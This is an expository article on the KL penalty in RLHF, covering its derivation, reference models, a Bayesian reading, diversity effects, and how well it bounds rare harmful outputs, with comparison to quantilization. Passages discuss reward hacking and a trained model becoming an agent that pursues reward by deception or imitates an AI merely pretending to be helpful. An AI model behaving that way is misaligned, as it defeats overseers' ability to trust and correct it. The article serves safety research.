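# The KL penalty toward a predictive base model in RLHF, and what it assumes

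## How the KL penalty ties a trained model to its base model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models to give answers that people prefer. A scoring program rates the model's answers, and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. Most developers who use RLHF also subtract a KL penalty from the score. The penalty grows with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the model's probabilities from those of an earlier, frozen model.

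The frozen model is a network trained to predict text, or a lightly tuned copy of one. Developers adopted the penalty because models trained without it tended to drift into nonsense, or into tricks that raised the score without helping the reader. AI safety researchers have taken an interest in it because a model that stays near a predictor of human writing might also stay near ordinary human conduct. Lambert reports in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that most RLHF implementations still used the penalty in 2026, although several recent recipes for reasoning models and agents leave it out.

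### From text prediction to reinforcement learning

Developers first train a neural network to predict the next token in a large body of text, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. The network gives a probability to every token that could come next. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the network's probability for a whole passage. A network with only this training is called a base model. It continues a prompt in whatever way its training text makes likely, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions of the same kind.

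Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, gives the clearest account of the standard sequence. OpenAI trained its base model, GPT-3, to predict example answers that contractors had written for about 13,000 prompts. The training objective was the same as in the first stage, but the text was different. An SFT model is therefore still a predictor, but it predicts how a hired labeller would answer instead of how a web page would continue.

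The third stage produces the score. Labellers ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI fitted a reward model to the rankings. A reward model takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns a single number, r(x,y). For each pair in which the labellers preferred answer y_w to answer y_l, training reduces the loss

−log σ( r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l) )

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. This gives the scores a definite meaning. If one answer leads another by 1 point, the reward model puts the chance that a labeller prefers it at 73 per cent; a lead of 2 points means 88 per cent. The scores are also fallible. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another only about 73 per cent of the time, and a reward model learns from a small sample of their judgements. The usual term for such a score is a proxy reward: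 training optimises it in place of what the designers want.

In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model is called the policy and writes its own answer to each prompt. The reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm adjusts the network to make answers with above-average scores more probable. The policy has no example answer to copy, so the score alone does not keep the policy's text similar to what it wrote at the start of this stage. Some developers replace the reward model with a verifiable reward, such as a unit test or a comparison with a known solution, and leave the rest of the process unchanged.

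### KL divergence and its direction

For a prompt x, the KL divergence of the policy π from the reference model π_ref is

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

where the sum runs over every possible answer y. To estimate it, one draws answers from the policy, takes for each the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability and the reference model's, and averages. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. The divergence is zero when the two models give identical probabilities and positive otherwise.

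Swapping the two models changes the KL divergence, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers, and the reference model gives them probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. A policy that never gives the third answer, but keeps the other two in the same ratio, diverges from the reference by 0.01 nats. A policy that always gives the third answer diverges by 4.6 nats, the natural logarithm of 100. If the two models were swapped in the formula, the policy that never gives the third answer would have an infinite divergence, because it gives zero probability to an answer the reference model sometimes produces.

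The penalty in RLHF is the KL divergence with the policy placed first and the reference model second. A policy therefore incurs little penalty for abandoning things that the reference model would have written, but a large one for taking up things that the reference model would hardly ever write. In supervised fine-tuning, as Lambert shows, minimising the loss amounts to minimising the divergence with the data placed first, which pushes a model to cover everything in the examples. The policy-first order better suits anyone who hopes that the penalty will suppress bad conduct. If the reference model gives a destructive action a probability of one in a million, a policy that takes the action every time incurs a penalty of 13.8 nats, but the penalty is very small if the reference model gives the action a fairly high probability.

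### The objective and its optimum

The policy's task in the last stage is to maximise

J(π) = E[ r(x,y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where E is the average over answers drawn from the policy. The KL coefficient β sets the price, in units of reward, of one nat of divergence. In practice trainers fold the penalty into the score of each sampled answer, which becomes r(x,y) − β·log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ).

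One can write down the best possible policy exactly. Multiply the reference probability of each answer by exp(r(x,y)/β). The products do not in general add up to 1, so call their sum Z(x) and divide by it:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x,y)/β ) / Z(x)

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(x,y) = β·log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β·log Z(x). Put this expression for the reward back into the objective and the reference model cancels, leaving

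J(π) = β·log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on the policy. By Gibbs' inequality, the second is never positive and is zero only when π and π* are identical, so π* is the unique optimum. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) gives the same derivation for any reward function and any reference model, and builds a simpler training method on the formula. The formula also has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior, and some researchers treat π* as a Bayesian posterior.

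Suppose the three answers above earn rewards of 0, 1 and 2, with the highest reward going to the answer that is least likely under the reference model. The multipliers are then 1, 2.72 and 7.39 at β = 1, and 1, 54.6 and 2,981 at β = 0.25.

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Optimal probability at β = 1 | Optimal probability at β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.90 | 0 | 0.74 | 0.03 |
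| Second | 0.09 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Third | 0.01 | 2 | 0.06 | 0.84 |

At β = 1 the policy still mostly resembles the reference model. Its average reward rises from 0.11 to 0.32, and its divergence is 0.12 nats. At β = 0.25 the answer that was one in a hundred has become the usual one, the average reward is 1.81, and the divergence is 3.67 nats. The reference model and the rewards are the same in both columns, so the difference comes entirely from the smaller coefficient.

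An answer with a reference probability of exactly zero stays at zero whatever its reward. But language models almost never give a probability of exactly zero, and enough reward can overcome a small one. If an answer is k times less likely than a rival under the reference model, it needs β log k more reward to be equally likely at the optimum. InstructGPT used β = 0.02, so an answer a million times less likely than its rival needs only 0.28 points more reward. On the reward model's scale, that difference means a labeller would prefer the answer 57 per cent of the time.

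Real training runs may not reach the optimum. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) tested this with a small version of GPT-2 and a fully known reward function, which let them estimate the best attainable reward at each level of divergence. After two million practice answers, their policies fell well short of that reward. Longer training closed most of the gap. How far a policy moves from the base model therefore depends on β and on how long and how well developers train it.

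### Divergence over a whole response

A language model writes one token at a time, and the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the log ratio for a whole response is the sum of the log ratios for its tokens. Averaged over responses that the policy writes, this gives

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[ Σ_t log( π(y_t | x, y_<t) / π_ref(y_t | x, y_<t) ) ]

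where y_t is the token at position t and y_<t stands for all the tokens before it. The total divergence over a response is thus the expected sum of the per-token terms, with both models reading the text that the policy has written so far. On any single sample the sum can come out negative; the true average cannot, and trainers have several estimators to choose from.

A KL figure can be an average per token or a total over the whole response, and the two can differ greatly. In their experiments on writing style, Ziegler and colleagues aimed for a total of 6 nats in one task and 10 in another over continuations of 24 tokens, or about 0.25 and 0.42 nats per token. An average of only 0.01 nats per token also comes to 10 nats when the response is 1,000 tokens long. A fixed penalty per nat does not cap this total, so capping it requires a KL budget, meaning a limit on the total over a response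 or episode.

The total divergence also doesn't show where in a response the two models differ. Ten nats could come from a slight change of tone in every sentence, or from two or three tokens that the reference model would almost never produce, with the rest of the response sampled exactly as the reference model would sample it.

Training algorithms differ in where they put the per-token terms. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), used to train InstructGPT, subtracts each term from the reward at its own token. Some simpler algorithms add up the terms and subtract the sum from the whole response's score. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which many developers use for reasoning models, usually puts the terms in the training loss rather than the reward. The Lambert textbook describes these variants.

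### Base model, SFT model and previous iterate

Lambert writes that the reference model in the KL penalty is most often the instruction-tuned model, and sometimes a checkpoint from an earlier round of reinforcement learning. People often describe the penalty as keeping the trained model close to "the base model", even when the reference is one of these other models.

InstructGPT's KL penalty measured divergence from a fine-tuned version of GPT-3, not from GPT-3 itself. This reference model had made two passes over the demonstrations, with 10 per cent pretraining text mixed in. It was also different from the SFT model that *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* uses for comparison, which had made sixteen passes. The penalty did not count the changes that fine-tuning had already made to GPT-3, so if a few thousand demonstrations had made some bad habit common,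 the penalty would have helped to preserve it. An argument about the finished policy that starts from what a pure text predictor would do has to account for this fine-tuning first.

OpenAI tied the final InstructGPT models more directly to GPT-3's pretraining data. It kept training them to predict samples of that data during reinforcement learning, because performance on standard language benchmarks had dropped in early runs. This added a term to the objective, separate from the KL penalty and with its own coefficient, that measures how well the policy predicts the pretraining text. The KL penalty compares the policy with another model on text the policy wrote.

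PPO adds another model, the previous iterate π_old, which is the most likely to cause confusion. In each round, the current policy writes a batch of answers, and the trainer takes several small steps on that batch before collecting a new one. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) found in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* that these steps can produce destructively large changes to the policy if nothing restrains them. PPO therefore compares the policy with π_old, the version that wrote the batch. Once the ratio of their probabilities for an action leaves a narrow band, typically 0.8 to 1.2, the objective stops rewarding further movement in that direction.

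Even within one round, this clipping is a soft restraint. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) notes that it limits the incentive to move but doesn't bound the probability ratio or the KL divergence. Across rounds, clipping doesn't hold the policy to its starting point, because each new batch brings a new π_old, and many modest steps in the same direction can take the policy far from where it began. InstructGPT was trained on 256,000 episodes in batches of 512, so π_old changed about 500 times, while the reference model in the KL penalty never changed.

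PPO also has an optional KL penalty, which adds to the confusion. Schulman and colleagues tried it as an alternative to clipping and found that it did somewhat worse on seven simulated robotics tasks. This penalty measures divergence from π_old, with the old policy as the first argument. It is meant to keep each update stable and has no connection to human text. A report that a training run "used a KL penalty" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies which model the divergence is measured from.

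### Origins of the penalty

The idea of penalizing a controller for departing from a default policy comes from KL control, a branch of control theory. The learning methods that grew out of it did not always use a very informative default. One used the policy's own previous iterate, and another used a uniform distribution over actions. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) used a trained predictor as the default, a small recurrent network that had learned from 30,000 songs to predict the next note in a melody. They froze one copy of the network and trained another by reinforcement learning to follow rules of composition, such as staying in key and not repeating a note too often.

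They did this because the rules were incomplete. A melody can obey all of them and still be dull, so they wanted to keep what the network had learned from real songs. The results mostly supported this choice. The share of notes in excessively repeated runs fell from 63 per cent to almost nothing, and listeners preferred the new melodies to those of the original network. A version trained on the rules alone drifted so far that its notes were about as probable under the frozen network as random ones.

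A second experiment in the same paper, on strings that encode drug-like molecules, was less successful. The generator could earn a high reward by writing one carbon atom after another, and Jaques and colleagues had to add penalties for that to the reward. The molecules were still simpler and richer in carbon than the frozen predictor's, partly because the predictor already gave carbon a very high probability, so staying close to it did little to prevent the shortcut.

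Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI extended the penalty to large language models and to rewards learned from human choices. For summarisation, their reference model was the pretrained GPT-2, a base model in the strict sense. For the style experiments, it was GPT-2 trained further on a collection of books, still by plain text prediction. They used the penalty to keep the policy's answers varied and within the range where the reward model's scores were meaningful. In the style experiments, the penalty was also part of the task, because labellers judged only whether a passage was cheerful or vivid, and the penalty was meant to keep it coherent and on topic. Because runs with the same β could end at quite different divergences, they sometimes varied β, raising it when the divergence was above a target and lowering it when the divergence was below it.

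A year later, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) moved away from a pure predictor. An OpenAI team first fine-tuned its models on summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts, then used the result as both the starting point and the reference. The penalty now had two stated purposes, to keep the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and to keep its outputs similar to those the reward model was trained on. In 2022, InstructGPT applied the same arrangement to a general assistant, with labellers' demonstrations in place of Reddit summaries. Its paper gives one reason for the penalty, to limit overoptimisation, which is training past the point where a higher proxy reward still means better answers. None of these four projects introduced the penalty to guard against a capable system doing deliberate harm.

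### Three assumptions behind the penalty as a safeguard

Using the penalty for that larger purpose requires three things to be true, and each concerns a different part of the formula.

1. The base model gives very low probability to bad conduct. The optimum multiplies whatever probability the reference model supplies, so the protection can be no better than that starting figure. A base model learns from text in which people lie, cheat and describe crimes, and fine-tuning may shift the figure in either direction before the penalty applies.

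2. Staying close can contain the reward's errors. The multiplier is exponential in r/β, and a mistaken score enters it in the same way as a correct one. Whether a given β or KL budget is tight enough depends on how large the mistakes are, and on how easily the policy can reach the answers that carry them.

3. Similar token probabilities mean similar behaviour. KL divergence adds up log ratios and takes no account of what the tokens do. A change of style across a long essay can cost more nats than the single altered character that makes a command delete the wrong directory.

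## The view that the base model is a prior to be updated

Developers usually justify the KL penalty by pointing to mistakes in the reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argue that the penalty would belong in the objective even if the reward were perfect. They treat the reference model as a prior, the reward as evidence, and reinforcement learning as a way to update the prior on that evidence.

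### Distribution collapse

Without the penalty, the objective is just the average reward. Any probability the policy gives to a lower-scoring answer reduces that average, so the best policy always produces the highest-scoring answer to a prompt. If several answers tie for the highest score, the best policy can divide the probability among them in any way but gives none to the rest. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse.

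A policy trained only to maximise reward would settle on a single output even if the reward had no flaws to exploit and the search were exhaustive. Suppose a perfect judge of poetry gives one poem 9.1 points and a thousand others 9.0. A policy that maximises the average score writes the 9.1-point poem every time. Korbak and colleagues list earlier projects in translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation in which training on reward alone made a model's text less fluent and less varied.

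### Reward as evidence

With the penalty, the optimum is π*, which is the reference model's probabilities multiplied by exp(r/β) and rescaled. For any two answers a and b to the same prompt, this means

π*(a) / π*(b) = [ π_ref(a) / π_ref(b) ] · exp( (r(a) − r(b)) / β )

This is Bayes' rule in odds form. The odds under the reference model are the prior odds, and the exponential is the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the evidence favours a over b.

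As the derivation of π* showed, maximising the penalised reward is equivalent to minimising KL(π ‖ π*), the policy's divergence from this posterior. This is variational inference, which approximates a hard-to-compute posterior by searching a family of distributions for the closest member. As the policy's divergence from π* shrinks during training, its divergence from the reference model, which the penalty measures, usually grows.

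The Bayesian reading is exact when the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a rater would accept an answer and β is 1. Suppose the reference model gives two answers equal probability, and a rater would accept the first 90 per cent of the time and the second 30 per cent. The optimal policy then gives them probabilities of 75 and 25 per cent. Drawing answers from the reference model and keeping only those the rater accepts would produce the same mixture without further training.

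Lowering β to 0.1 raises each acceptance probability to the tenth power, as if ten independent raters all had to accept the answer. The first answer's share then exceeds 99.99 per cent. Similarly, InstructGPT's coefficient of 0.02 counts each of the reward model's scores fifty times, and removing the penalty amounts to treating the evidence as certain.

A real likelihood has a fixed scale, but developers choose β by trial and error. Korbak and colleagues concede that their account offers little help in choosing it. They also could not explain why the average reward in earlier RLHF experiments rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence.

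They argue for this account mainly by comparing methods. Reward maximisation without a divergence term degenerates, while generative distributional control, which fits a model to a target distribution without maximising any reward, gets results comparable to RLHF's. They conclude that RLHF works because it minimises a divergence. The comparison suggests that reward maximisation is unnecessary, but it doesn't show whether a predictor of human text is the right prior.

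### The reference model inside DPO's loss

*Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO) uses the same optimum to train a policy without a separate reward model. The loss for training a reward model depends only on the difference between two answers' rewards. At the optimum, each reward is β times the log ratio of the optimal policy's probability to the reference model's, plus a term that is the same for both answers and so cancels. Putting the policy in place of π* gives a loss for each pair:

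−log σ( β·log( π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β·log( π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) )

Training requires only the labelled pairs and the two models, and the policy generates no text during it. For each answer, the loss uses the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's, and it falls as the policy raises this ratio for the preferred answer or lowers it for the other. The policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so both ratios are 1 and the predicted preference is 50 per cent, even if the reference model already heavily favoured the preferred answer. With a different reference model, the same labels would produce a different loss and a different final policy.

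The reference is usually the SFT model. If a developer uses someone else's preference data and doesn't have the model that wrote the answers, *Direct Preference Optimization* recommends training a substitute to predict the preferred answers. In Bayesian terms, this counts some of the evidence twice, because the preferred answers shape the prior and are then used again to update it.

### The conditioning hypothesis

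A Bayesian update can only reweight what the prior already contains. In *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues considered what this would mean for safety. Conditioning a predictor means asking what text would be likely if some fact held, as a user does by starting a prompt with a newspaper's name. Their "RLHF conditioning hypothesis" is that RLHF also conditions the model, through the reward. If so, the finished model would still be a predictor, restricted to the kinds of text that score well.

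The feared alternative is that RLHF turns the predictor into an agent that pursues high reward, possibly by deception. Developers could make a conditioned predictor safer by choosing the condition carefully, but they would have no reason to expect that to work on an agent, which could keep pursuing its own objective under any condition.

Hubinger and colleagues thought the hypothesis plausible but uncertain. Predicting people requires some machinery for modelling how people plan, and reinforcement learning might keep that machinery while discarding the rest of the predictor. A simple goal, plus the ability to work out what earns reward, might also be easier to encode than a complicated condition. They wrote that a KL penalty would be an effective way to make the hypothesis true if the result of Korbak and colleagues held in practice. But that result describes the output probabilities at the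 optimum, while the hypothesis is about how the network arrives at them and how it behaves on new inputs.

Even a faithful update could select the wrong condition. A reward for helpful answers fits "This is a very helpful AI", but Hubinger and colleagues point out that it also fits "This is an AI pretending to be helpful". If the two would write equally rewarded text, the odds formula implies that their relative probability stays the same as in the reference model for any β. One remedy they propose is asking people how probable it is that an output has a specific property and using the logarithm of that probability as the reward, so that developers know what they are conditioning on. They also favour a bounded reward, because it limits the size of the update.

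Their greatest worry was that the predictor would imitate other AI systems. They had a GPT-3.5 model write a short article titled "The future of AI". When they asked it to predict who had written the article, it answered "an AI writer". This is weak evidence because, as they acknowledge, instruction tuning may have biased the model towards that answer. Their argument from chess is stronger. An exceptionally strong game almost certainly came from exceptional human players in 1990, but from a computer by 2022. Similarly, rewarding work better than people normally produce shifts the update towards AI authors, and some of the authors a predictor could imitate are dangerous. It could imitate such a system without any examples in its training data, as long as it assigns some probability to one existing.

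### Is human text worth staying close to?

This view assumes that the reference distribution, including its variety, is worth preserving. Some AI safety researchers argue instead that a model should usually give whichever answer looks best given the information it has, with no randomness, and that staying close to web text is a hack used in place of a better reward. If a user wants ten different drafts, the developer can reward differences among them rather than rely on the variety found on the web, which isn't obviously the right kind.

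Korbak and colleagues grant that in translation or summarisation people may care only about the best output, but they still see two benefits in keeping a full distribution. First, the spread of a model's answers shows how uncertain it is, and larger models' uncertainty estimates are fairly well calibrated. Second, the single most probable output is often poor, and methods that combine many sampled answers do better. Both benefits are practical, and they matter more for a system that answers questions than for an agent that has to choose one action.

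Another defence of the prior is that nobody has a perfect reward. If human text already reflects much of what people know and value, the reward only has to correct the prior, and only has to be accurate on roughly similar text. This is a good reason to use a penalty, but it doesn't support the original claim that a perfect reward would need one too.

In principle, a good enough reward can override any prior that gives every output some probability. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives an example where the desired distribution has two peaks. The reward for each output is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio of its desired probability to its reference probability, and the policy that maximises the penalised reward then matches the desired distribution exactly. But to write such a reward, a developer would already have to know how probable every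 output should be.

### Does the penalty preserve diversity?

Korbak and colleagues credit the penalty with keeping the original model's fluency and variety. Whether it keeps them depends on how large the differences in reward are relative to β.

If several answers earn the same reward, the odds formula keeps their relative probabilities the same as in the base model. Suppose a base model tries an invalid strategy on a maths problem 40 per cent of the time and three valid ones 36, 18 and 6 per cent of the time. If the valid strategies all earn the same reward and the invalid one earns less, then as β approaches zero, the optimal policy uses the valid strategies 60, 30 and 10 per cent of the time.

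Without a penalty, every way of dividing probability among the valid strategies is equally good, and the outcome depends on the training algorithm. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified model that first picks a strategy and then writes an answer. Without the penalty, the model ends up using only the valid strategy that was most likely at the start, which in the example is the first one. With a penalty that shrinks towards zero but never reaches it, training converges on the base model conditioned on the strategies that the training problems support. This result is good support for the Bayesian view, although the proof assumes a linear model trained to convergence.

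A small simulation in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) gives similar evidence. It rewarded two separate regions in a set of 100 actions. Policies trained with GRPO covered both regions whenever β was above zero. Policies trained with self-distillation, in which a model learns from a copy of itself that has been shown a correct answer, collapsed onto one region at every value of β. This happened because the copy assigns higher probability to answers like the one it was shown.

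Even slight differences in reward can greatly change how likely answers are relative to each other. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) point out that linear differences in reward become exponential differences in probability. At β = 0.001, a reward advantage of 0.01 multiplies an answer's probability relative to another's by about 22,000, compared with the reference model. If two correct answers earn equal rewards, one that starts out 1,000 times rarer stays 1,000 times rarer, even if β is lowered. In both cases, a policy can lose variety by reaching the optimum exactly.

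*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) shows that if the reference model gives every action some probability, so does the penalised optimum, and it concludes that the policy cannot collapse. This appears to contradict GX-Chen and colleagues, but the mathematics of the two papers is compatible. A nonzero probability is a very weak standard for ruling out collapse, because a user who draws a hundred answers will almost certainly not see one with a probability of 1 in 22,000.

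Researchers disagree about what to change. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) start from the common finding that models trained with verifiable rewards get better at solving problems on the first attempt but often get worse when they have many attempts. They argue that the field has focused on the usual policy-first KL divergence and overlooked other measures. GX-Chen and colleagues found that reversing the order of the two models in the penalty can also produce a concentrated optimum, so this change alone does not reliably solve the problem.

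*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to maximising average reward, which the KL term merely opposes. Its remedy is to divide each outcome's reward by the policy's probability of producing it, so that rare successes count for more. GX-Chen and colleagues instead raise the reward of good but rare answers enough to cancel the prior's preference for common ones. At β = 0.001, an answer 100 times rarer than its rival needs only 0.0046 more reward. In their tests on language models and a molecule generator, the method increased variety without reducing quality.

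Nicolicioiu and colleagues also tried a direct bonus for variety, on a task where a language model had to find paths through a graph. All their runs included a KL penalty, but ordinary GRPO still produced relatively few kinds of path. Adding the bonus raised the number significantly. On diversity, these results support the researchers who wanted to put variety into the reward, though the last two methods also kept the penalty.

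Cheng and colleagues also measured variety in a full-sized model. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base, a 14-billion-parameter base model, on mathematics problems and compared its solutions to 240 questions before and after training. With equal numbers of responses from each model, the average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. The share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts usually fell too, even as first-attempt accuracy rose. But on one planning task that the base model rarely solved, that share rose from 34 to 51 per cent.

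About 13 per cent of the trained model's responses used a strategy that did not appear in the base model's 16 attempts at the same question. Training may not have created these strategies, because a strategy that the base model uses 2 per cent of the time has a 72 per cent chance of not appearing in 16 attempts. The experiment also compares a trained model with its base, rather than runs with and without the penalty, so it doesn't isolate the penalty's effect.

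Hubinger and colleagues took the loss of variety in RLHF models as a hint that training departs from the Bayesian ideal, and might also do so in more dangerous ways. The work of GX-Chen and colleagues means that this inference needs a narrower test, because dropping lower-scoring answers may be optimal when β is small. A clearer sign of departure would be a change in the relative probabilities of answers that earn the same reward, since the penalised optimum keeps these the same as in the base model.

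## The view that the penalty limits damage from a wrong reward

The usual reason for the KL penalty, given in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is that a policy trained on the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors.

The KL penalty is attractive for safety because designers don't need to list the reward's errors in advance. Jaques and colleagues had to notice the strings of carbon atoms before they could penalise them. A KL penalty lowers the score of every answer that is unlikely under the base model, including exploits that nobody has thought of.

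### Where the reward model is accurate

People usually compare answers from the SFT model, so the reward model is trained on few answers of any other kind. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) attributes overoptimisation to this narrow training data. As training changes the policy, its answers look less like the ones people compared, and the reward model's scores become less accurate. Collecting more comparisons of the SFT model's answers may not help, because even with unlimited comparisons, the trained policy can be worse than the best possible policy. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) also links reward hacking to policies that drift from a reward model's fixed training data.

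If the reward is wrong mainly for the kinds of answers that labellers have rarely judged, the penalty is largest where the errors are most likely.

This argument works best when the reference model also wrote the answers that people compared. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, however, OpenAI fitted its final reward models partly to more than 8,000 comparisons between summaries from two earlier reinforcement learning policies, which were 9.4 and 19 nats from their supervised model. The final policies ended far from theirs, at 14 and 18 nats, but the reward models had been trained on summaries from policies about as far away. Collecting new comparisons as the policy moves is thus another way to keep the reward accurate, and it can justify a looser penalty.

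### Summaries at increasing divergence

The same OpenAI team ran an early test of how far a policy can safely move by training policies against one early reward model with different KL coefficients. Labellers then compared the policies' summaries with Reddit users' own. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, people liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted, and eventually they liked the summaries it scored higher less than those it scored lower.

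The team published samples from a policy that had moved 250 nats from its reference, or more than 5 nats per token. Its summaries followed much the same template for a post about a broken fridge as for one about a roommate's rent, with a complaint that someone "stubbornly" did something, a row of question marks, and a misspelt plea for help. They still gave the rough gist of each post. The final 1.3-billion-parameter policy was 18 nats from its reference, and people preferred its summaries to the human-written ones 61 per cent of the time. It was trained with a better reward model, so the two results don't show exactly how far a policy can move before its summaries start to get worse.

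The test is good evidence that a tight enough penalty prevents gross failures of this kind, but weaker evidence that KL divergence measures the damage. The team also tried best-of-N sampling, in which the supervised model writes N summaries without further training and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. When best-of-N and PPO reached the same average reward, labellers found their summaries about equally good, although the PPO policy was further from the supervised model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) later found that the penalty acted much like stopping training early.

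### The guarantee for rare events

People who see the penalty as a safeguard also hope that it will keep rare disasters rare. One can calculate exactly how much a limit on divergence guarantees here. Take any event, such as the model writing a command that deletes the user's files. Let p be its probability under the reference model and q its probability under the policy. Now sort all possible answers into two groups, those with the event and those without it. Grouping answers can never increase the divergence between two models, a fact known as the data-processing inequality. The divergence between the two-group versions is therefore at most the full divergence:

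q·ln(q/p) + (1−q)·ln((1−q)/(1−p)) ≤ KL(π ‖ π_ref)

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) uses the same step in a proof about how much information a proxy reward must contain about the true reward. The table gives the highest q that the inequality allows for several KL budgets, each for a whole response.

| Probability under the reference model | 0.01 nats | 0.1 nats | 1 nat | 10 nats |
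|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 0.82% | 3.7% | 22% | 100% |
| One in a million | 0.16% | 1.2% | 9.5% | 76% |
| One in a billion | 0.08% | 0.68% | 5.9% | 52% |

A KL budget of 1 nat allows the policy to raise the probability of a one-in-a-million event to about 9.5 per cent, which is about 95,000 times its probability under the reference model. If the event is a thousand times rarer under the reference model, the limit falls only to 5.9 per cent. A budget of ln(1/p) allows the policy to make an event with reference probability p certain, so 10 nats is enough for any event more likely than about one in 22,000.

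A policy can reach these figures, so no tighter limit can be proved from the KL figure alone. To reach them, the policy must multiply the probability of every answer containing the event by one factor and the probability of every other answer by another. The penalised optimum does this if the reward model gives answers containing the event a fixed bonus and otherwise scores all answers equally. If the reward has no connection to the event, the policy gains nothing by making the event more likely and q may stay close to p, but this protection depends on the reward.

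The guarantee is strong only if the total KL budget is very small or the reference probability extremely small. To guarantee that a one-in-a-million event stays below one in a thousand, a developer would need a budget of about 0.006 nats for the whole response. With a budget of 10 nats, guaranteeing that an event stays below 1 per cent requires a reference probability of about one in 10^437 or less. OpenAI's final summarisation policies moved 14 and 18 nats from the reference model, and 13.8 nats is enough to make a one-in-a-million event certain.

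Language models give probabilities as small as one in 10^437 to individual long passages. But a great many wordings can usually cause the same disaster, and p is the sum of their probabilities.

Other divergences give better protection. *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie--Read Divergences* (2026) derives similar limits for a family of measures that average a power of the probability ratio. The order-2 measure averages the square, so large ratios count for much more. A limit of 1 on this measure would let a one-in-a-million event reach a probability of only about 0.14 per cent. Every policy within that limit also has a KL divergence of at most 1.1 nats from the reference, but a KL limit of 1.1 nats alone would let the same event reach more than 9.5 per cent.

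### Quantilization

One can also cap the largest probability ratio directly. Jessica Taylor proposed a method for this, quantilization, while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety research group. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces it as an alternative to maximising a flawed utility function. A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution over actions, such as how likely a person is to take each one. It ranks the actions by the proxy utility, keeps the best-scoring fraction f of the distribution, and picks an action from that fraction at random.

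Discarding all but the best fraction f of the trusted distribution makes each remaining action at most 1/f times as likely as before. The probability of any event also grows by at most this factor, however many actions can cause it. The same limit applies to expected harm, provided that harm is never negative. A 0.1-quantilizer, which draws from the best tenth, therefore has at most ten times the expected harm of the trusted distribution.

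A 0.1-quantilizer has a KL divergence of 2.3 nats from its trusted distribution, and it can raise the probability of a disaster from one in a million to at most one in 100,000. If a developer instead allowed any policy within 2.3 nats of that distribution, the probability of the same disaster could be 20 per cent. KL divergence is an average, so it can stay low even when one event becomes about 200,000 times as likely.

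Best-of-N sampling has a similar cap. An event can appear in the chosen answer only if it appears in at least one of the N samples, so its probability is at most N times its probability under the reference model. With N = 64, the probability of a one-in-a-million event stays below 64 in a million. The KL divergence from the reference model is then 3.2 nats, and a limit of that size on KL alone would allow the event's probability to rise to about 27 per cent.

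Taylor also proved that quantilization is the best strategy under certain assumptions. Carey explains the reasoning in *When to use quantilization*. Suppose a developer knows only that the trusted distribution has a small expected hidden cost. In the worst case, all of that cost falls on the action whose probability the new policy has multiplied the most, so the size of the harm depends on that largest multiple. Among policies with the same cap on that multiple, a quantilizer earns the most proxy reward.

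Carey adds that an agent whose objective mixes reward with an action's log probability under the trusted distribution tends to settle on a single action, which could do unlimited hidden harm. The RLHF penalty also includes the policy's own log probability, which spreads the optimum over many answers. If rewards lie within a range R, no answer is more than exp(R/β) times as likely under the optimal policy as under the reference model. For a range of 1 point, capping this ratio at ten requires β of at least 0.43. At InstructGPT's β of 0.02, the cap is about 5 × 10^21, far too large to be useful.

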